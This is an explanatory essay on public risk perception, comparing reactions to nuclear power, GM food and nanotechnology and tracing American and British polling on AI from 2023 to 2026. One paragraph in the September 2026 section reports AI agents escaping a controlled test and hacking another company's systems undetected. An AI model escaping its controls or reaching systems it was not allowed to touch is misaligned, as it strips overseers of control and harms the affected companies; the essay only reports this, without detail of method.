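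The word "amplification" is also disputed. Critics such as Rayner and Rip objected that the word implies that experts' estimates are the true level of risk and that the public distorts them. Kasperson and colleagues had denied in 1988 that any "true" risk exists apart from how people think about the world. Yet they also wrote of people underestimating some risks, which makes little sense without a standard to compare against. Busby and Duckett proposed studying how people explain each other's reactions without treating anyone's view as correct. This avoids the objection, but researchers who take this approach cannot say whether the alarm at Love Canal was excessive.

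It is also unclear what society is said to amplify. An article from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the question of whether the news coverage or the risk itself has grown. One solution is to use the word as engineers do, comparing the signal that enters an amplifier with the one that leaves it. Researchers can likewise compare what people hear with what they pass on, without needing to know whether it is true. Moussaïd and colleagues did this with a message passed along a chain of ten people. The message became shorter and less accurate, and Jagiello and Hills (2018) report that the risk was amplified along the way.

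Comparing a warning with the version people pass on can show that they changed it, but not that they made it less accurate. For familiar hazards, researchers can check both versions against the number of deaths. They have no such number for a speculative risk, so when the public is more alarmed than the experts, either group could be closer to the truth.

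## Why nuclear power and modified food alarmed the public and nanotechnology did not

The worst harms attributed to nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and nanotechnology were all speculative when people began to argue about them. Nuclear power and GM food met years of protest and, in some countries, bans. Nanotechnology met very little opposition, although its critics described an outcome as bad as the end of all life. A good explanation of public fear should account for this difference.

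### American opinion before and after Three Mile Island

The first complaints about nuclear power were modest. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, environmentalists in the 1960s objected to power plants releasing warm water into streams. Fallout from weapons tests then made people ask about reactor waste, and in 1979 the film *The China Syndrome* introduced audiences to the idea of a meltdown. Engineers thought a meltdown very unlikely. A 1975 study for the US government, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Cohen and Lichter reported in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts remained strong supporters even as public opposition grew.

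Americans had begun to turn against nuclear power before any serious accident. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* cites polls in which supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s but only two to one in October 1978. By then 56% opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% favoured one, a sharp reversal of earlier results.

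In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. Before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who didn't by 26 percentage points. The margin fell to 1 point just afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, disappeared for a while when a presidential commission published its findings in the autumn, and stood at 12 in January 1980.

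The accident hardly changed what people said about safety. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by two points, to 30%. Many people may have already expected such an accident, since between half and three quarters rejected the idea that it was a freak event.

The recovery did not last. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

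Earlier polls suggest that the accident hastened a decline in support that had already begun. Among people with an opinion, support had fallen from 75% to 67% in roughly two years. At that rate, opponents would have caught up by about 1983 even without the accident, and they did become a majority in the 1980s. Two polls are weak evidence for such a projection, but Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, also conclude that the accident reinforced a trend that began in the mid-1970s.

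The Three Mile Island accident explains even less of the industry's decline. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Annual growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% to 3%, leaving utilities with far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates were rising towards 20%. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Public opinion may still have influenced the industry, because protest could have raised costs before 1979 too.

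### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout over much of the Northern Hemisphere. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared polls from 11 countries. Opposition to nuclear power rose in all of them, by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia but only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half of the increase remained.

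The rise in opposition correlated at 0.82 with a country's average radiation dose, and Hohenemser and Renn considered this surprisingly rational. The correlation shows that people reacted more where there was more fallout, but not that the size of their reaction matched the risk. By Hohenemser and Renn's rough estimate, the extra risk of fatal cancer was between 4 and 8 in 100,000 even in Poland, which had the highest average dose outside the Soviet Union. The risk of fatal cancer from other causes was about one in five. Governments in countries with heavy fallout also tended to do more to protect people, such as restricting milk and vegetables, and those measures may have caused some of the alarm.

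*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports on a sample of Dutch citizens questioned two months before the accident and three times after it. Their attitudes became more antinuclear within a month and less so over the next five, but by the end of 1987, more than a year after the accident, they were more antinuclear than in any earlier survey. The changes people reported in their own attitudes were only weakly related to the changes the researchers observed.

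This affects what we know about public opinion after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when a tsunami cut the power that kept the reactors under control. A few weeks later, a well-known survey in 42 countries asked people how their opinion of nuclear power had changed. Bauer and colleagues instead compared polls taken before and after the accident, and found that support for nuclear power fell almost everywhere. The median fall was half as large as after Chernobyl and about one and a half times as large as after Three Mile Island.

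Distance from Japan made no significant difference among countries other than Japan. But countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl tended to react strongly again, with a correlation of 0.84 across 11 countries. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to cultural memory, meaning the shared images and stories through which a country interprets a new accident. That may be right, but Italy had the largest fall both times, and one such country can account for much of a correlation in so small a sample.

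### Why support recovered

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy. *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports 61% support in 2025, one point below the 2010 record. A majority opposed it only in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when petrol was cheap. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that 59% wanted more plants, up from 43% in 2020. Supporters most often said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, while opponents most often mentioned safety.

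People still like nuclear plants less when they are nearby. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area. Opponents of a local plant now outnumber supporters by 8 points, down from margins of 13 to 29 points in polls between 2001 and 2007.

Opinion has recovered in Japan too. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reported in February 2023 that a newspaper's poll had found the first majority for restarting reactors since Fukushima, 51% to 42%. Three years later the same newspaper's poll found 51% to 35%, according to NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026). Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) found only 44.7% in favour, but 29.2%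 of respondents had no view. In January 2026 the company that ran Fukushima restarted a reactor at another of its plants after almost 14 years. Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026) links the change in opinion to higher electricity bills after the reactors closed and Russia invaded Ukraine.

Germany's nuclear phase-out has outlasted the public alarm behind it. The country began phasing out nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last plant in 2023 (DW). By April 2025, 55% of Germans wanted to return to nuclear power (Shelton, *German poll*, 2025). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in March 2026 that he regretted the phase-out but could not reverse it. His environment minister argued that the phase-out had made Germany much safer (German Federal Environment Ministry, *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power*, 2026).

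### How Europe turned against modified food

The first GM foods sold well in Britain. In the early 1990s, shops began selling cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, and two supermarket chains added GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996. Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, write that some campaigners objected but consumers generally received both products well. Nettleton (1999) recalls that the paste sold briskly even though it was labelled as modified.

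Critics feared that genetically modified (GM) food might harm people who ate it and that altered genes might spread to wild plants. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) note in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that scientific assessments found no risks unique to GM crops.

In March 1996 the British government announced that a new form of a fatal brain disease had probably come from beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years telling people that beef was safe. Later that year American GM soya began to arrive in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it. Officials gave similar assurances about the soya, soon after the public had learned that the ones about beef were wrong.

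The alarm in Britain peaked over an experiment on rats. In August 1998 the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. His institute suspended him for announcing the results before other scientists had reviewed them. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* published a letter from 22 scientists about his work, and GM food was the lead story in the national news for more than a week. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that the experiment was flawed. By then the argument had spread to labelling, large corporations and the impartiality of ministers.

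Supermarkets added to the alarm about GM food when they removed GM ingredients from their own products. A small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace did so first, and larger chains followed to protect their sales. This was a reputational cascade among companies, since each had reason to drop the ingredients whether or not it thought them dangerous. According to Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, people in discussion groups took the removals as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

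Gaskell used surveys from 1996 and 1999 to sort people across the European Union by whether they found GM food useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Opposition rose from 39% to 53% among people who answered every question and gave one of the common combinations of answers. The table's last two columns also include everyone else.

| View of GM food | Clear views only, 1996 | Clear views only, 1999 | Everyone, 1996 | Everyone, 1999 |
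|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support it and see no risk | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Support it despite a risk | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Oppose it | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |

Among all respondents, the share of consistent opponents rose by only 4 percentage points, while the share of supporters fell by 11. By 1999, more than half of Europeans fitted none of the three groups.

### Why Americans did not follow

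Americans were eating far more modified food than Europeans. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports that over half the American soybean crop came from GM seed by about 2000. Yet Lynch and Vogel, whose work Just Food summarised, saw little sign of a broad consumer backlash.

The United States had no scandal like BSE. It also had about 1,300 biotechnology companies, compared with 485 in the EU, so more people had reason to defend the industry. According to Gaskell, American regulators had settled their rules after a long debate before modified crops arrived, while European governments were still arguing about theirs. Many Europeans also doubted that a government could regulate an industry fairly while promoting it. *The politics of GM food* (1999), from the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, listed the narrow remit of British regulators among the problems.

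People at the time often blamed the British press. Times Higher Education reported in October 1999 that a speaker in Cambridge had attributed the difference between Britain and America to national newspapers and Pusztai's results. The European survey is evidence against this. Among people with clear views, 53% of Britons opposed GM food, the same as the EU average, compared with 81% of Greeks, 70% of Austrians and 25% of the Dutch. Britain had most of the BSE cases as well as the Pusztai affair, so neither can explain why opinion varied so much within Europe. Both may still have affected opinion across the continent, because news of them crossed borders.

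Greece had become much less supportive since 1996. Gaskell suggests that the reason there may have been an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts.

Americans and Europeans probably differed more in their attention to GM food and their policies on it than in their beliefs about its safety. American law did not require labels, so most shoppers had no occasion to refuse GM food. When Pew surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, more people called GM food unsafe than safe in the United States and across most of Europe. There are fewer good comparisons from 2025 and 2026 for GM food than for nuclear power.

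The EU approved no new GM products from late 1998 until 2004. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates this unofficial moratorium to 1999, when several governments said they would block approvals. It traces much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events not directly related to genetic engineering. The EU now requires labels and case-by-case approval, and governments may ban the cultivation of even approved crops.

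Gene editing, a newer technique, can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered such plants too. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to exempt edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding, while keeping the old rules for plants with more extensive changes. The agreement included a two-year transition period, so the stricter rules still govern edited crops at the end of 2026.

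### The machines that did not frighten anyone

The fear about nanotechnology started with a calculation by the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings, or ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion machines. If they could build copies from ordinary matter and nothing stopped them, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. People called this outcome "grey goo".

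Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much larger audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research.

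Most experts dismissed the runaway machines. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that no mechanical hand could place atoms one at a time, because its fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler rejected this argument, but wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that useful molecular factories would not need to copy themselves in the wild. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-copying machines were possible in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that people might inhale loose nanoparticles, and recommended testing these as new chemicals.

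Campaigners did try to raise the alarm about nanotechnology. The ETC Group, which had also opposed GM crops, called for a moratorium in 2003, and British newspapers wrote about grey goo when Prince Charles took an interest. No major government stopped the research. The EU has required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics since 2013, a mild measure compared with its GM rules.

Satterfield and colleagues (2009), in *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies*, combined 22 surveys, mostly from North America and Europe. People who expected the benefits to exceed the risks outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one, and about 44% were unsure. If everyone else took a side, about 42% expected more benefit than risk and about 14% expected more risk than benefit. Most people knew little about the subject, as Kahan's team also found in its experiment. Pollsters now seldom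 ask about nanotechnology, so public opinion of it in 2026 is unclear, but there is no sign of a mass campaign against it.

### What separates the three

Three cases can't establish much about what causes public fear. Suppose a factor is unrelated to public fear and present for half of all technologies. It would still have a one in eight chance of being present for nuclear power and GM food but absent for nanotechnology. Anyone who considers 20 such factors can expect two or three to seem to explain the whole difference. Researchers also compare these technologies because they know how each one turned out. Comparing reactions to a single technology across countries or uses is often more informative.

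Dread doesn't explain the difference well if it depends on how terrible the worst outcome would be, because grey goo would kill everybody and few people worried about it. It may explain more if it depends on what a technology brings to mind. Nuclear power shared its name and its radiation with the bomb, while nanotechnology probably made people think of sun cream or nothing at all. This explanation fits GM food less well, because GM food had no such history. In Gaskell's survey, 84% of opponents of GM food agreed that they dreaded the idea of it, but so did 31% of supporters who saw no risk.

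Distrust of governments does not explain the difference well either. British people heard about grey goo only four years after the row over Pusztai, from many of the same newspapers and under the same government, but they did not turn against nanotechnology. After Chernobyl, 63% of the French thought their government was not telling the truth, yet opposition to nuclear power rose less in France than in most of the countries Hohenemser and Renn compared. Distrust may make alarm worse once it has started, as it seems to have done with GM food.

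Signal events appear to explain all three cases, but partly because of how we define them. If an incident counts as a signal event only when it alarms people, any technology that has not alarmed them will lack one. Nanotechnology had a candidate in 2006, when about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano. The manufacturer withdrew it, tests later found no nanoparticles in it, and the story faded. Pusztai's potatoes had harmed no human being, and the evidence against them was also poor, but they set off a national argument. Journalists and campaigners were already interested in GM food, which suggests that an incident needs people ready to publicise it.

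Large movements fought nuclear power and GM food, but no group of comparable size fought nanotechnology. Such movements can cause public concern, but they can also result from it, since campaigners may choose issues the public already responds to. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* compares protest after Chernobyl in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and explains it partly by each country's politics and partly by the threat itself. Campaigners also need a target. Protesters could gather outside a reactor and shoppers could refuse GM tomato paste, but nanotechnology was harder to target because it was a loose name for thousands of unrelated products.

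Perceived benefit explains some differences that dread and trust do not. In 1999 only 13% of Europeans with clear views opposed putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines, although this sounds at least as unnatural as modified maize. Europeans saw a use for the medicines but little use for modified food. Support for nuclear power recovered when energy became expensive. People were also promised better medicines from nanotechnology, and did not have to give up anything familiar to get them. But perceived benefit cannot explain the reaction to Chernobyl in 1986, because Europeans needed electricity as much just after the accident as just before it.

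The most plausible explanation combines these factors. People became alarmed when a widely publicised incident gave organised opponents an opportunity, and they stayed alarmed for longer when they saw little need for the technology. Nanotechnology may have escaped public alarm because most people never noticed it. If so, the surveys that Satterfield and colleagues combined are a poor guide to how the public would react to a real accident. Satterfield and colleagues also warned that people so unsure of their opinions could easily change them.

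## How concern about AI has changed since 2023

Few people ever noticed nanotechnology, but AI has been hard to ignore since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pollsters have asked about AI often, but usually with different wording each time. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data covering many years are rare. Wording affects answers so much that only a question repeated in the same or nearly the same words can show whether concern has grown.

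### Up, down and up again

Two American survey series cover most of the period. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov (2023) began asking in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited in Pew's surveys and the share who were very or somewhat concerned in YouGov's.

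| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov, end of humanity | | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |

The share of people in Pew's surveys who were mainly concerned about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. Most of the increase seems to have come from people with mixed feelings, because the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest survey, so the small changes after 2023 could easily be due to chance.

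Concern in YouGov's polls fell and then recovered. YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern in November than in April, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the low point of 36%, from a poll that ended in early December 2024. YouGov (2025) found that concern was back to 43% by June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each and margins of error of about four points. The ten-point fall is too large to be chance, but the difference between 43% and 45% is within the margin of error.

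Gallup found a similar dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. On these two measures, Americans in early or mid-2026 were about as worried as three years earlier, although AI had become much more powerful.

The early part of YouGov's series looks like the cycle Downs described, in which an alarming event captures the public's attention and people then lose interest. The later rise in concern is harder to explain, because no single event in early 2025 stands out as its cause. Other measures worsened at about the same time. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The share who told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March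 2026. Some of that second increase may have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. These increases all came before the incidents and warnings of summer and September 2026.

### The young and the liberals

The average in Pew Research Center's series stayed steady while some age groups moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good rose by 17 points over those three years while the national figure fell by one point, so older people as a group must have become less negative.

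Concern has also risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, the increase among them alone would have added nearly six points to the national figure.

It is unclear when this gap opened. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. Liberals' views may have shifted mainly after that poll, or they may have shifted earlier without much effect on the party figures, because many Democrats do not call themselves liberal. A month earlier, YouGov asked almost the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. A typical poll includes only 300 to 400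 people from each party, too few to reliably distinguish the four-point gap for AI from the nine-point gap for "a technology".

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is larger for strong concern about AI than for concern of any kind. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, while 89% and 78% were at least somewhat concerned. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in a *Politico* poll from the same month, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate.

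### Did the warnings of September 2026 change minds?

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. At first neither company knew. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. By mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development.

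These were good candidates for signal events. The hack did little damage compared with a reactor accident, but it suggested that the developers did not fully control their systems. The people giving the warnings knew those systems well. The news also reached the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed reports of companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026).

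Two pollsters had asked the same question before September, and neither found a clear change:

| Question | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% |

The difference between two polls is less certain than either poll alone. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points, so a true rise of more than three points is unlikely. For Reuters/Ipsos, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. An increase of a point or two would fit both results. Reuters described 39% as the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but this is weak evidence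 of a trend, because one of the polls had to be the highest even if opinion never changed.

However, neither question was about what the insiders were warning of. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan meals might read about Coxon and start to fear for her grandchildren, yet still say that AI does more good than harm in her daily life. YouGov's question about the end of humanity is a better test, and it shows a large rise among liberals. But the rise could have come from the hack, the resignation, the executives' statements or a trend already under way. Separating these would have required polls every week or two through the summer.

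The most striking figures from September come from new questions, so they cannot show a change. For example, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 63% in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In October and early November, polls about the midterm elections measured how AI ranked among voters' priorities, but they do not show whether September's level of concern lasted.

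### Whom people fear and whom they believe

Although most Americans are concerned about human survival, they worry more about what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. Respondents could pick only one, so many of the 52% may fear agents too. But YouGov's spring poll asked about each danger separately and found a similar pattern, with 63% very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 56% about political propaganda, and 18% about the end of the human race.

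Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In September, 45% told Quinnipiac they had no trust at all in them, and another 29% said they trusted them "not so much". This question was also new, but Gallup has asked for several years whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who trust them at least somewhat fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, which is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. So trust was already low while concern was falling, and the small decline since then cannot explain much of the renewed concern.

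About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If 74% of Americans distrust these leaders and half think their warnings are sincere, at least roughly a quarter must hold both views. This is reasonable, because people expect executives to praise their own products and so learn little when they call them safe, whereas a warning that a product might kill everyone seems to go against the executive's own interest. The 26% also have a point, since such a warning makes the product sound powerful, which could help sell it.

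### Jobs

Fear of unemployment may explain part of the change, particularly among young people. Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and the share who said yes rose from 64% to 71%. The table compares this share with general concern in each age group.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
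|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

The more a group's expectation of job losses rose, the more its concern rose. With four groups, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The effect could also run the other way, since people who come to dislike AI for some other reason may be more likely to believe it will destroy jobs.

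YouGov's results fit this explanation less well. About 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI in July 2023, and that share has stayed within a percentage point since, while concern about the end of humanity fell and then rose again. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, yet people's view of AI's effect on society worsened for much of that time. Quinnipiac, by contrast, found that the share of workers concerned about AI making their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Fear about jobs may therefore have contributed to the worsening of opinion in 2025 and 2026, but it probably did not start it.

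### Personal use and data centres

Americans' view of AI worsened as they used it more, although familiarity often makes a hazard less frightening. The share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026.

People who use AI a lot have a more positive view of it overall. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But heavy users may be more afraid that it will cause human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. People who have seen what AI can do may find it easier to believe that it will be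 both very useful and very dangerous. Alternatively, people who already used AI often in early 2023 may have been enthusiasts who followed the debate closely. Either way, increased use does not explain why the public's view of AI became more negative, because users view it more favourably than non-users.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are a more visible grievance. Between the spring and summer waves of Annenberg's 2026 panel survey, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, with sharp increases in both parties. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which is not a significant change. If anger about data centres were making people more afraid of AI itself, that share should have started to rise, unless the effect takes longer than a few months. Opponents gave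 mostly practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

### Party cues

Elite cues could explain why conservatives' concern about AI stayed the same while liberals' rose. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that followers use to form an opinion on an issue. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and presented AI as an economic priority. Conservatives may have heard the same alarming news as everyone else and discounted it, and some liberals may have become more worried because Trump dismissed the warnings.

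But the parties' positions were not clear to most people before September. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. People cannot easily follow a cue from a party whose position they do not know or share, although a statement from Trump might have more influence than one from the party.

The split could also have causes unrelated to politicians. Young Americans are more liberal than older ones, so the rise among liberals and the rise among the young may be partly the same change. Published results that give age and ideology separately don't show whether young conservatives also became more worried. To test whether people take cues from politicians, a pollster could tell a random half of respondents what Trump has said about the danger, ask everyone how concerned they are, and compare the two halves within each party.

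### Britain and other countries

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first poll, but the share rose by ten percentage points in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). ChatGPT became widely known that year, and senior figures in the field signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These events happened within months of each other, so it is unclear from the poll which mattered more. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was rising again after that month's warnings.

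British opinion also varies with political outlook. In a report published more than a year before the September warnings, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of uses of AI. Trump does not lead a British party, so at least some of the difference between left and right probably comes from people's values or their attitude to business rather than from his statements.

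There is much less evidence about trends elsewhere. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found mixed evidence on whether attitudes were becoming more positive or negative. People generally thought AI more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it, but most people in North America and Europe did not expect to lose their own jobs to it in the next few years. Americans are likewise more pessimistic about the country's prospects than about their own. It is an open question whether the September warnings alarmed people outside the English-speaking countries. Finding out would help separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of following American party leaders or living near an American data centre, since most people in those other countries do neither.

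### Concern without votes

Even after September, AI was far from voters' top concern. Just before the midterm elections, Khatib (2026) reported in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important, and the same share said this about health care. Immigration and crime were among the other leading concerns. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, also found that the economy ranked first, and that clear majorities in both parties said the future of democracy was very important to their vote. In an AP-NORC survey that did ask about AI, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

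Few senior congressional staffers had expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News asked them which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living, while 6% named AI or data centres (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The same share of voters happened to put AI in their top two in Jain's poll that autumn. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether AI became more important to voters in between.

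These rankings may understate AI's effect on votes. A man whose electricity bill rose because of a data centre will probably tell a pollster he is voting on the cost of living. The poll that EconoTimes cites alongside AP-NORC's found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, so there may be many voters like him. But he wants a lower bill, and he might be satisfied if the company built its data centre in another state.

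Salience can also change suddenly. In a conversation published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 after the Supreme Court did so. The comparison is imperfect because voters already knew what an abortion ban was, and many had strong views about it. Few people have thought about what they would want the government to do after a serious AI accident, so their current poll answers are a poor guide to how they would vote after one.

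## How far experts and the public disagree about risk

Journalists and officials often judge whether the public is too worried about something by asking experts. That is sensible when experts have counted the victims, but it is less clear what they know about a harm that has never happened. Researchers have compared experts with the public since the 1970s and have usually found experts less worried, though not about every hazard. Researchers still disagree about why.

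### Thirty hazards, four groups

The best-known comparison is *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), in which four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Three were groups of lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people. The fourth was a group of professional risk assessors. The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the riskiest. Slovic republished them in 1987.

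| Hazard | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts disagreed with the other groups about much more than nuclear power, the famous case. Across all 30 hazards, the League's ranking correlates at 0.92 with the Active Club's and 0.82 with the students', but only 0.59 with the experts'. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, yet its overall ranking was slightly further from the experts' than the League's was.

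The researchers then compared the risk ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which covered 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers thought the experts took "risk" to mean simply annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only loosely. Four things predicted the League's and the students' ratings almost perfectly: how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, how many deaths they expected in a normal year, and how many they expected in a disastrous one.

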